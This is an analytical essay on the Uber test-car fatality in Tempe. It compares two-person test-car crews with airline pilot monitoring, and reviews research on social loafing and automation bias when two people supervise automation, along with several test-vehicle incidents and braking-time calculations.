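Uber gave the NTSB a record of everything the tablet displayed and everything Rafaela Vasquez did with it on the night of the crash. Nineteen minutes and 25 seconds before the impact, the ADS alerted her that it was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later and tagged the event. Ten seconds after that, she switched the ADS back on. She did not touch the tablet again, and it displayed nothing that needed a response.

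The operator was therefore not tagging data when the car hit Herzberg, despite what she told investigators. A second operator who only took over the tagging would not have changed what she was doing in those last seconds.

Tagging an event on the tablet at the wrong moment could still have been fatal. Herzberg came into an attentive driver's normal field of view when the car left a curve, about 243 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. A two-second glance at the tablet, starting as the car left the curve, would have used all of that time. The NTSB's margin is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. At the braking rate the police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, so the driver had closer to 2.7 seconds to start braking. After the glance,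 that would have left 0.7 seconds to see Herzberg, understand the situation and press the brake.

The added duty could also have indirectly made it normal to look down, though this is an inference that nothing in the crash record confirms. When a colleague did the tagging, the driver had little reason to look at the middle of the dashboard for long, but a lone operator had a reason several times a shift. A downward glance may therefore no longer have looked like a breach of the rules to the driver or to a supervisor checking the video.

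Uber's written rules did not clearly distinguish permitted from prohibited device use. According to the NTSB, the company's disciplinary policy called for dismissing anyone who handled an electronic device at the wheel, and it named tablets as an example. Yet the job required drivers to tap a tablet. Uber presumably meant personal devices. After the crash, its internal audit recommended clear guidelines on using personal devices for private and work purposes. It also recommended a formal process for approving and testing changes to the tablet's design before they reached the whole fleet, which suggests that the earlier process had been informal.

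This point should not be overstated, because drivers evidently take up other activities even without a work tablet. Drivers in the 100-Car study had no tagging to do but still spent 23.5 percent of their driving time on things other than driving, such as eating, smoking or talking to passengers. Glancing at a tablet for two taps is also very different from watching a television show.

Moving the tagging back to the passenger seat made it simpler to review alerts from the cabin camera Uber added after the crash, because supervisors did not have to work out whether the driver had been tagging.

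### Recording events without a second person

A company can take tagging off the driver without adding a colleague, and each way of doing so loses something different.

The simplest way to keep logging from distracting the driver is to do it after the car returns to base. Uber's cars already recorded video and sensor data, and its staff regularly reviewed segments of the video. The log also held the time of every takeover, so the driver could easily have labeled each one after parking instead of using the takeover icons on the road. This method is limited by the driver's memory, because some events would have happened hours before the debrief. With 20 events to cover in 15 minutes, the driver would also have only 45 seconds for each.

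Events that did not end in a takeover are harder to find afterward, and a tag is valuable mainly because it marks where in the recordings an engineer should look. At an average of 20 mph, a million miles of testing produces 50,000 hours of recordings. Watching them all at normal speed would take as many staff hours as putting a second operator in every car. Software that can search video would reduce the work, but someone would still have to know what to search for.

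With voice notes, the driver can record the reason for a tag without reaching for anything, but talking can still be distracting. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, drivers who used their cars' voice systems looked less at the road and mirrors and more at the dashboard displays. A recorder with no screen might avoid that problem. During a demanding mental task in the same experiment, drivers looked at the road ahead more but checked their mirrors less. A short remark such as "braked for a shadow" is much easier than either task, so these results probably overstate the harm of brief notes, but not of long explanations in heavy traffic.

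A button on the steering wheel is quicker still, and a driver can learn to find it by touch. Drivers in the 100-Car study had a similar button above the rearview mirror for marking incidents. A single button records when something happened but not what it was, so an engineer may open the log and see nothing unusual. Three buttons could reproduce Uber's three categories, but drivers would make more mistakes. A driver who grabs the wheel in a hurry may also press a button by accident.

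Automatic capture requires no action from the driver. The 100-Car researchers also used it, choosing sensor readings that would flag parts of the recording for closer review. A test car could save the surrounding minute whenever it brakes hard, swerves or hands over control. But triggers find only the kinds of trouble that engineers have anticipated. On the night of the Tempe crash, the ADS reported no sensor or system failures, even as it repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. A trigger for unstable classifications might have exposed the problem on earlier drives.

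These methods work better together. Automatic triggers could record the abrupt events, and the driver could record the rest with a button and a few spoken words, hardly looking down. This combination would collect most of what Uber's tablet did, so tagging alone is a weak reason to pay for a second operator. However, drivers can use the button and voice note only for what they have noticed. A tagger in the passenger seat can also record a cyclist whom both the ADS and the driver missed, if the tagger was looking up.

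## How airline crews divide flying and monitoring

Airline pilots, like the crew of a two-person test car, work in pairs to supervise automation that does most of the steering. Airlines have had decades to work out what the second person should do, and researchers have observed crews in flight to see how well that person does it.

### The two roles

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends cockpit procedures to airlines in advisory circulars. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), a circular the FAA lists as active, defines the pilot flying as whoever controls the aircraft's path at a given moment. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, so the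 junior pilot often flies while the captain monitors.

The pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on, and the FAA wants this pilot to avoid distractions from it. If the pilot flying has to do something distracting, they should first hand control of the aircraft to the other pilot, who accepts it aloud. Uber's lone operators had no one to take over the car when they wanted to use the tablet.

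Airlines used to call the second role "pilot not flying". The FAA switched to "pilot monitoring" in its *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), arguing that it made more sense to describe pilots by what they do than by what they don't. When the old term was in use, airline manuals often listed the second pilot's other duties, such as paperwork, passenger announcements and operating the landing gear, but seldom defined what that pilot should monitor.

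The title "event tagger" had a similar flaw. An Uber employee with that title could reasonably conclude that tagging took priority over watching the road.

### One altitude change, step by step

Suppose an airliner is flying on autopilot at 15,000 feet and a controller clears it to descend to 11,000. An especially common mistake is to set the autopilot to 10,000 instead. The Flight Safety Foundation's *ALAR Briefing Note 3-2* cites an analysis of altitude deviations, which are errors of 300 feet or more. In nearly 40 percent of them, the controller had assigned 10,000 feet and the crew had set 11,000, or the reverse.

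Airlines differ in who does what, but a crew that followed the examples in the FAA's 2003 circular and the foundation's note would proceed roughly like this:

1. The pilot monitoring reads the clearance back to the controller, who listens for mistakes.
2. The pilot flying enters 11,000 in the autopilot's altitude window, points at the number and says aloud which altitude the controller assigned.
3. The pilot monitoring points at the same window and also says which altitude the controller assigned. If the two pilots disagree, they ask the controller.
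4. Once the aircraft is clearly descending, one of them announces "leaving fifteen thousand for eleven thousand".
5. A thousand feet before the new altitude, one of them calls "one thousand to go". In clear weather, one pilot then watches the instruments while the other looks outside for traffic. In cloud, both watch the instruments.
6. If the aircraft fails to level off, the pilot monitoring says so and the pilot flying corrects it.

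The spoken parts are callouts, short prescribed reports in which one pilot tells the other what they see or are about to do. In steps 2 and 3, each pilot has to say a number, so a pilot who misheard the clearance will say the wrong altitude aloud and the other can object. If both could just answer "checked", the mistake might stay hidden. The FAA discourages such generic answers on checklists for much the same reason. The two checks are not fully independent, because the pilot monitoring hears the first number before giving the second and, if unsure, may simply repeat it.

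*Altitude deviations*, an analysis of ten pilots' reports of errors in this task, treats the pilots and the automation as one system that can detect and correct its own mistakes. This view is helpful because each step allows for the possibility that somebody got the previous one wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the procedure works. In slides for the Royal Aeronautical Society, US Airways described a version in which the pilot not flying set and announced the new altitude, and the pilot flying pointed at it, repeated it and later made the thousand-foot call. The airline reported that its rate of altitude deviations had fallen significantly, and 465 of the 492 pilots it surveyed said the procedures had made them more aware of altitude. But the program also brought pilots and controllers together and gave crews limited immunity for reporting errors, so the callouts may not be the only reason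 deviations fell.

Some airlines have also removed duties that kept the second pilot from monitoring. The FAA describes one that dropped a required passenger announcement at 10,000 feet because the crew was likely to receive a new altitude or radio frequency at that point. At another, the first officer had to radio the company after landing. During the call, first officers stopped following where the captain was taxiing, and some aircraft strayed onto runways. The airline told crews to make the call only when necessary and, in most cases, only after crossing all active runways. A test-car company could similarly forbid tagging and calls to base near busy junctions, where the driver most needs a second lookout.

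### Learning to speak up

A monitoring pilot who notices a problem still has to get the other pilot to act on it, and several crews in the 1970s failed at this. On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, then ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The first officer and flight engineer had talked about the fuel but did not make the captain understand how urgent the situation was.

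In 1979, NASA held a workshop for airlines and researchers on failures of this kind. It led to training called cockpit resource management, later renamed crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to share tasks, communicate and challenge one another's errors. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) outlines the program the FAA recommended at the time. Pilots first learned the ideas in a classroom. Full crews then practiced in simulators and reviewed videos of their own performance, and instructors and managers were supposed to reinforce the lessons in daily work.

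The FAA now advises airlines to prescribe what the pilot monitoring should say, when to say it and how assertively. If an aircraft on approach is slightly too high, the pilot monitoring might call "one dot high", referring to the scale on an instrument, and expect to hear "correcting". If the pilot flying does not respond to two successive challenges, the pilot monitoring can say "I have control, going around", take over and abandon the landing. Silence may mean the pilot flying is incapacitated, which is not always obvious. A fixed number of challenges also makes it easier for a first officer to take over, because they do not have to decide for themselves that the captain is unfit to fly.

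The NTSB suggested that first officers may hesitate to question a captain's decision because it could look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Telling a captain that a switch is in the wrong position is easier because the correction is not open to argument. Failures to act are especially hard to challenge. A captain who should abandon a landing may have many seconds to do so, and there is no single moment when the first officer clearly should object, so the first officer may keep waiting in the hope that the captain will act.

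A test-car driver who should take over but doesn't is making this kind of error. The passenger-seat operator has good reasons to wait a little longer, because the ADS may still correct itself and the driver may be about to brake.

### Whether CRM training works

Pilots' attitudes improve after a first course, but the NTSB cites research by NASA and the FAA showing that those attitudes tend to revert if nobody reinforces the lessons. Attitudes are also weak evidence of behavior, since a first officer can believe in speaking up and still say nothing to an irritable captain.

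Accident data matter more but are harder to interpret. In 1997, the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported on 169 accidents involving major US airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance had contributed to about 30 percent of them, and in at least a third of those, about 15 accidents, the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. These figures don't measure how many accidents CRM training prevented.

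The long-term trend in passenger deaths doesn't show whether crew resource management (CRM) made flying safer either. The NTSB's study reports 0.42 passenger deaths per million boardings for 1970 to 1978 and 0.18 for 1986 to 1988. CRM spread during those years, but aircraft and air traffic control were also improving. The remaining evidence is crew behavior, which observers can record directly on ordinary flights.

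### How often monitoring catches an error

The NTSB's 1994 study covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions were a cause or a contributing factor, including the one in Portland. Investigators identified 302 errors. Seventy of them were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error, and at least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, or 84 percent. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident. The records did not show whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or noticed it and said nothing.

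The 84 percent figure shows that failed monitoring is common in accidents, but not how often monitoring fails overall. The NTSB studied only crashes, so its sample left out every flight on which a monitoring pilot caught a dangerous error in time.

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from procedure, however minor. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight. The crews caught or discussed only 18 percent of them.

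The share varied enormously with the type of deviation:

| Deviation | Observed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Aircraft systems set up incorrectly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Callouts made late or not at all | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Checklist steps done while reading the list instead of beforehand | 48 | 1 (2%) |
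| Checks skipped | 113 | 1 (1%) |

The last three rows mostly cover failures of the safeguards themselves, and few people correct a colleague for leaving out a callout. Errors in operating the aircraft are more relevant to what a second person contributes. Crews caught 35 percent of these overall. This figure doesn't isolate the second pilot's contribution, because pilots may also catch their own errors. It also leaves out errors that a timely callout prevented.

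Dismukes and Berman cite higher rates from other research, 36 percent in earlier cockpit observations and 63 percent in a simulator study. They think their own figure is lower partly because they counted trivial deviations and partly because simulators do not reproduce all the pressures of a real flight. Only one observer could ride on each of their flights, so nobody could check his notes, and he could judge where pilots were looking only by the direction of their heads.

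In the 31 flights that the researchers analyzed for consequences, 89 percent of the deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard, while 9 percent put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or flight path. The most common lapse was a late or missing "one thousand to go" call, which occurred 140 times. The autopilot usually leveled the aircraft at the right altitude anyway. The call would have mattered only if someone had set the autopilot incorrectly, which pilots seldom experience. Automation complacency can therefore affect the person checking as well as the person at the controls.

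Two people can also miss the same thing several times. In 2005, a Helios Airways crew took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressurization set to manual. The pilots had missed the setting during their preflight preparations and on the checklist before starting the engines, and they missed it again on the checklist after takeoff. They then misread the warning and passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died.

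Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 percent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1 percent. The accidents the NTSB studied fit this pattern. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of them, although captains fly only about half of all flights. Captains may choose to fly the difficult legs, so the NTSB also looked at the 15 accidents least likely to be biased in this way, and the captain was flying in 13. If captains had flown half of all comparable flights, a count of 13 or more would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. The NTSB drew no conclusion from this imbalance, but a simple explanation is that aircraft are safer when the monitoring pilot feels free to interrupt.

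Crews that monitor well also seem to manage errors better. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) cites observations in which crews rated "poor" or "marginal" at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as those rated "good" or "outstanding". This does not prove that monitoring caused the difference. Weak crews may be weak at everything, and observers may rate a crew's monitoring harshly after watching it mishandle an error.

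Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB's 2019 hearing on the Tempe crash, had worked on pilot monitoring since the 1990s. He was the lead author, with Morrison and colleagues, of *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, which draws on incident reports that pilots send to a system run by NASA. He also gave a talk called *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking: The Problem that Never Went Away*.

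*Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, 1998) reviewed 107 incidents. In 35 of them, the pilot not flying reported being too busy with other duties to catch the other pilot's error in time. Thirteen of those 35 pilots had been looking down, usually to do paperwork or program the flight computer. The FAA cites another study in which 30 percent of monitoring errors occurred while a crew member was programming that computer. Tagging on a laptop is similar work, so moving it to the passenger seat protects the driver's attention but takes up some of the second lookout's.

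### How a test car differs from a cockpit

Pilots can usually check the aircraft against a definite target. If a controller has assigned 11,000 feet and the aircraft is at 10,500, either pilot can point out the error. A test car has a speed limit and a planned route, but it has no assigned distance to keep from a cyclist or assigned moment to brake for someone at the curb. The passenger-seat operator therefore often has to judge whether the car is making a mistake, which makes it harder to know when to speak.

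A callout that compares the software's display with the road comes closer to the altitude check. The passenger-seat operator might say "cyclist on the right, tracked" when the screen shows the cyclist, and "cyclist on the right, not tracked" when it doesn't. The second message warns the driver before the car has done anything wrong. However, this callout requires a screen that shows what the ADS has detected, which Uber's tablet did not do while the car was moving. Reading the screen also takes the operator's eyes off the road. Pilots deal with this by having one person look down and the other look up as they approach a new altitude, but they do this for about a minute, not a whole shift.

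Uber's co-pilots had defined duties and made at least one kind of callout, for road signs. But according to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving unit had no standard operating procedure at the time of the crash. Without a standard wording and a required reply, a driver may mistake a warning for conversation, and the passenger-seat operator can't tell whether the driver has heard it. A company could fix this cheaply by writing a few callouts and having its crews practice them.

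Controls are more expensive to add. Both airline pilots have a full set, so one can take over after the other ignores two challenges. In one of the FAA's examples, the pilot monitoring acts even sooner. If the wing panels that help slow the aircraft have not come up after landing, this pilot calls "no spoilers" and immediately moves the lever. A passenger-seat operator could intervene in a similar way with a second brake pedal, like those in driving-school cars, but braking hard for a hazard that isn't there could cause a rear-end collision.

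If the driver of a test car doesn't respond, an operator who can't take control can only keep talking. The crew also can't easily swap roles. A pilot who needs to look at a chart can hand control to the other pilot in a few seconds, while a test-car driver has to stop and change seats.

Uber's initial training lasted three weeks. New operators spent the first week on company rules, instruction and driving tests, and an experienced operator coached them for the next two. They learned to work in both seats, which should have helped each person understand what the other needed to hear. After the crash, outside consultants recommended adding proficiency tests and recurrent training. The evidence on pilots' attitudes suggests that recurrent training is important for communication, because the effect of one lesson on speaking up may not last.

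Rank may be less of an obstacle to correcting the driver in a test car when both operators have the same job and training. New employees riding with their coaches are an exception. But equals can also be reluctant to correct each other, particularly if they will spend the rest of the shift together. Dismukes and Berman note that frequent challenges over harmless deviations can make a cockpit tense, and the same is probably true of a car.

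They also found that crews on their first flight or first day together made substantially more deviations. Keeping the same two operators together might therefore help them communicate, although the result doesn't show whether the benefit keeps growing after the first day.

The largest difference is the time available. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute takes a minute to level off after the "one thousand to go" call, which is long enough for two challenges and a takeover. In Tempe, even an attentive driver would have had only two or three seconds to start braking. That would give a crew time for at most a single word, such as "brake", that the driver has practiced obeying without first looking for the reason.

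## Whether two watchers catch more than one

Two operators who sit side by side and know about each other do not fail independently, so multiplying their individual miss rates does not give a reliable estimate of how often both will miss a hazard. If each misses one hazard in ten, multiplying predicts that both will miss only one in a hundred. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey explain in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) that this reasoning comes from engineering, where a backup component greatly improves reliability as long as it fails independently of the first.

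### The arithmetic

Suppose each person misses a hazard with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same hazards. The probability that both miss a hazard is then

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both watchers miss when their misses are unrelated, and the second adds the overlap. The table's inputs are illustrative, not measurements of real crews.

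| Each person's miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |

If each person misses 10 percent of hazards and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the passenger-seat operator misses 37 percent of the hazards that the driver misses. Together they miss 3.7 percent of all hazards, which is still much better than one person. But if sharing the task makes each person less careful, so that each misses 20 percent, the pair is hardly better than one careful watcher, and at about 22 percent it has no advantage.

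The formula counts a hazard as caught if either person notices it. In a car, the passenger-seat operator also has to get the driver to act, so the real benefit is smaller.

### Why two people miss the same things

Two people can miss the same hazards even if neither influences the other, because some hazards are harder to see. For example, nine hazards in ten might be easy, with each person missing 5 percent of them, while the tenth is hard, with each person missing 55 percent of those. Each person would then miss 10 percent of all hazards, but both would miss 3.25 percent, more than three times the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent. Nearly all the double misses would involve hard hazards, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing at night.

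The two front seats have almost the same view. A van that hides a cyclist from the driver will often hide the cyclist from the passenger-seat operator, and glare or rain affects both. Both may also be tired late in a shift.

Shared trust in the software is another common cause. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that announced when something needed a response. The aid failed to announce six events, all visible on the instruments. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid relied on it to tell them when to look, even though the researchers had warned them it was imperfect. An ADS can have the same effect on both people in a test car. If the car approaches a traffic light smoothly, each may assume that the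 ADS has detected it.

### Why each person may try less

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task when individual effort is hard to identify. Cymek and colleagues cite a theory that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect the result. One diligent person can usually check an automated system adequately, so a partner's effort can seem unnecessary.

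Skitka summarizes a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen.

Cymek and colleagues had 36 participants, all but one of them students, run a simulated chemical plant on a computer for about 48 minutes, either alone or in pairs. While participants ordered supplies and changed coolant, an automated system made 144 diagnoses of conditions in the plant's reaction chambers. Participants had to open two pieces of raw data to check a diagnosis fully. The researchers told those in pairs that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's performance would count. Partners could not see each other's screens and were not allowed to talk.

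| | Diagnoses fully checked, of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| One person sharing the task | 85 (59%) |
| A pair, counting a check by either partner | 125 (87%) |

People who shared the task each checked significantly less than people who worked alone. Pairs left 40 percent fewer diagnoses unchecked than lone workers did (19 against 32), but the difference was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the gain from a second person. A 40 percent reduction would be valuable, but the experiment was too small to establish whether it was real.

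Pairs led clearly for only the first two of twelve blocks, or about eight minutes. The lone participants then improved and nearly caught up, while participants with partners checked slightly less as time went on. Participants with partners did not report lower motivation, so a company might not discover loafing by asking its operators.

The pairs' disappointing result came from reduced effort, not from a tendency to skip the same checks. Both partners skipped the check on 13 percent of the diagnoses, compared with the roughly 17 percent expected if they had skipped checks independently. A crew looking through the same windshield could put in less effort and also miss the same things.

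The automation in that experiment never failed, so the researchers measured how often people checked it but not how many failures they missed. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both in two further experiments. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25 percent fewer failures than those working alone, and together the pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

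A 25 percent drop would erase the benefit calculated earlier. A person who catches 90 percent of hazards alone would catch 67.5 percent when sharing the task. Together, two such people would miss 10.6 percent of hazards even if their misses were unrelated, slightly more than the 10 percent one person would miss alone. A smaller drop can give a different result. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who wrote about nuclear security, in which each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15 percent. In that case, crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger crews are less reliable than one person.

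Earlier experiments by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey and colleagues in 2013 also found that people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss failures. Cymek and colleagues point out that neither study compared a pair's combined performance with one person's, so the studies show that loafing happens but not whether it cancels the benefit of the second person.

### Crews and automation bias

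Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not alert them to it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the aid. An operator who fails to brake for a pedestrian because the automated driving system (ADS) has not reacted makes an omission error.

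Skitka's second experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, the "pilot" steered with a joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while solving 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The computer aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Across both groups, pilots missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

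This experiment is the closest to a two-person test car, because one person had the controls and the other combined watching with desk work. Its result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that two crew members miss events independently. If a lone person misses 31 percent of the events, two independent watchers should both miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected a gap that large, although it could have missed a small benefit. It does not show whether the co-pilots missed the events or noticed them and failed to tell the pilot.

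Students who also received training about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported the same pattern, apparently from the same experiment, so the two publications should probably count as one piece of evidence. The result suggests that warning test-car operators about overreliance will not be enough to make them notice what the software has missed.

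There is less evidence on professional pilots. Cymek and colleagues report that a 2001 article by Mosier and colleagues found no obvious benefit from teamwork in aircrews. According to Skitka, NASA's parallel experiment with pilots used only two-person crews. Such an experiment can show that automation bias persists in pairs, but not whether pairs are less prone to it than individuals.

### From the screen to the road

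People may loaf less in a car. The driver knows that the other person cannot steer or brake, so it would be unreasonable to leave an emergency to them. Both people could be hurt in a crash. Looking at the road takes less effort than opening raw data, and colleagues can talk, whereas Cymek's participants could not. The passenger-seat operator is more tempted to loaf than the driver, particularly if the company treats the driver as solely responsible for safety, as Uber said it did before the Tempe death.

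Other differences suggest that social loafing could be worse in test vehicles than in the laboratory. Test operators work for hours, often on familiar routes, and may spend weeks with the same partner. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) examined loafing in people who work with robots. According to Robohub's report on the study, loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know that researchers are watching them. The researchers expected a much greater loss of motivation in longer shifts with routine tasks and little feedback. One of them, Cymek, told Robohub that this idea needs testing in real workplaces with skilled workers.

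The laboratory results make the one-in-a-hundred calculation implausible, because people did not perform independently even when partitions separated them. The results do not provide a miss rate for a test car or a correlation between two watchers' misses there.

### Incidents with two people aboard

Reports of test-vehicle incidents show where a second person might have helped, but not how often two-person crews fail, because they leave out the errors a second person caught in time, as airline accident records do.

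In December 2016, a bystander in San Francisco filmed an Uber car running a red light. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the light had been red for about three seconds and a pedestrian was stepping into the crosswalk. Uber suspended the operator and said a human had been driving. Issac and Wakabayashi (2017), in *Uber lawsuit highlights the rush to conquer driverless cars*, then reported, citing internal documents and two employees, that the car had been driving itself. Uber's mapping programs had failed to recognize six traffic lights in the area. In a later statement published by Axios (2017), Uber acknowledged that the technology had required human intervention, but said the operator "had time to intervene".

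This car may not have had two people in it. Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes Uber's cars as having a driver and an engineer in the front seats, but Uber's statements about the filmed car mention only the driver. If an engineer was aboard, they had the yellow light and three seconds of red in which to warn the driver. At a steady 25 mph, a car covers 110 feet in three seconds, so the driver could have braked in response. Traffic lights are designed to be conspicuous, so if both people missed this one, misplaced trust or distraction is a more likely cause than a poor view.

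Simpson's *Witness Saw Uber Robot Car Drive Through Red Light Three Weeks Ago* relays a café owner's account of a different Uber car, with two people inside, that ran a red light a few weeks earlier. The café owner said the man behind the wheel had his hands off it and was talking to a passenger with a laptop, and that another vehicle had to brake abruptly. This is one person's recollection, and Simpson's organization, Consumer Watchdog, was campaigning to stop Uber's tests. If the account is accurate, neither the driver nor the passenger stopped the car at the red light.

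In Tempe in March 2017, a Honda turned left across the path of an Uber test car and hit it, and the Uber car struck a pole and rolled onto its side. Insurance Journal's *Police Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017) reports that two Uber test drivers were in the front seats and that the car was driving itself. Police cited the Honda's driver for failing to yield. Patrick Murphy, the operator behind the wheel of the Uber car, told police that the light had turned yellow as the car entered the intersection at 38 mph. He said he had no time to react because traffic in another lane had created a blind spot.

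The passenger-seat operator had much the same view as the driver, so would probably not have seen the Honda much sooner. Both people had a better chance to act before it appeared. According to Business Insider, Uber programmed its cars to hold their speed through a yellow light if they had time to clear the intersection, and trained operators to take over if they were uncomfortable with that. The Truth About Cars' *Autonomous Uber That Crashed in Arizona May Have Been Less Innocent* (2017) argues that the car had failed to react to the changing light and the slowing traffic. If the operators had treated the blind spot itself as a hazard, the driver could have slowed down, and the other operator could have prompted this by saying "can't see left".

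In April 2022, a truck testing software made by TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, suddenly veered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. A driver and a test engineer were aboard, and neither was hurt. According to an internal account described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the automated driving system before engaging it. The truck then carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. Contreras reports in *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA* that the driver regained control only after the truck had touched the barrier.

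The engineer could do little once the truck swerved. Earlier, the engineer could have checked whether the system was ready and, if it wasn't, told the driver not to engage it. But TuSimple told NHTSA that the driver and the engineer had engaged it together without completing the setup. Two people who carry out a step together can make the same mistake, unless one of them has the separate job of checking that step.

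Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that blaming the whole accident on human error was misleading. They said the system should not have let anyone engage it in that state and should have ignored such an old command. According to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*, TuSimple later changed the software so that nobody could engage it until it was fully functional, and acknowledged that the system and the driver were both responsible. When a computer can test for a condition, an automatic lock like this is a better safeguard than a second person, who may forget to check.

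### Making the second person count

Giving the two people different tasks makes them less likely to miss the same hazards. This can be worthwhile even if the passenger-seat operator then sees less of the road. When the two people's miss rates differ, the chance of a double miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the driver misses 10 percent of hazards. If the other operator also watches the road and misses 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, 5.6 percent of hazards are missed by both. If that operator instead compares the road with a display of what the ADS has detected, the operator's miss rate might rise to 30 percent while the correlation falls to 0.1. The share missed by both would then be 4.4 percent. These inputs are again illustrative.

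Individual accountability has the best experimental support, because it restored the pairs' advantage in Cymek's 2018 experiments. A company could review cabin video for both seats and tell each operator how often they looked at the road or the display when they should have. The camera alert that Uber introduced after the Tempe death responded to the driver's gaze, so it would not detect a passenger-seat operator who had stopped watching. But merely telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

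Requiring the passenger-seat operator to make callouts, as airline crews do, would help the driver tell whether that person is watching. If the operator has to say "red" at every red light, an unexpected silence gives the driver a reason to check. The company could also compare recordings of the callouts with the traffic lights in the car's video to count how many callouts each operator missed. It would have to keep doing this, because crews can let callouts lapse, as airline pilots do.

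## Whether a warning from the passenger seat comes in time

A passenger-seat operator without a brake can prevent a crash only by speaking soon enough for the driver to act. In the Tempe crash, the lone operator of Uber's car was looking down for most of the six seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB's record is detailed enough to estimate how soon a colleague watching the road from the other front seat would have had to speak.

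### How long the car had to brake

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet ahead. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view of her from the driver's seat from then on. But the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB also considered the moment the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet from the point of impact. An attentive driver's normal scan of the road would then have included her. The operator looked back at the road only about 1 second before impact.

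The car was traveling at about 44 mph, and police tests showed that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB subtracted this from the time to impact and concluded that a driver had to be braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve (the subtraction actually gives 1.8), or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

This limit is cautious, because the car covers less ground once it brakes. Working from distance gives a later one. At 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, the stopping distance is

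64.5² ÷ (2 × 0.92 × 32.2) ≈ 70 feet

The car covers 70 feet in 1.1 seconds, so ideal braking could have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before impact. That is about 2.7 seconds after the curve, or 4.3 seconds after the first detection. The NTSB does not give these figures, but they follow from its speeds, distances and braking rate. A driver who braked at the NTSB's limit of 1.9 seconds before impact would have stopped about 50 feet short of Herzberg.

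The later limit leaves no room for error. Green points out in *Death By Uber Part 2* that brakes take a moment to reach full force after the driver touches the pedal. The delay was small in the police tests, but the officer driving was ready to brake.

### How long a warning takes

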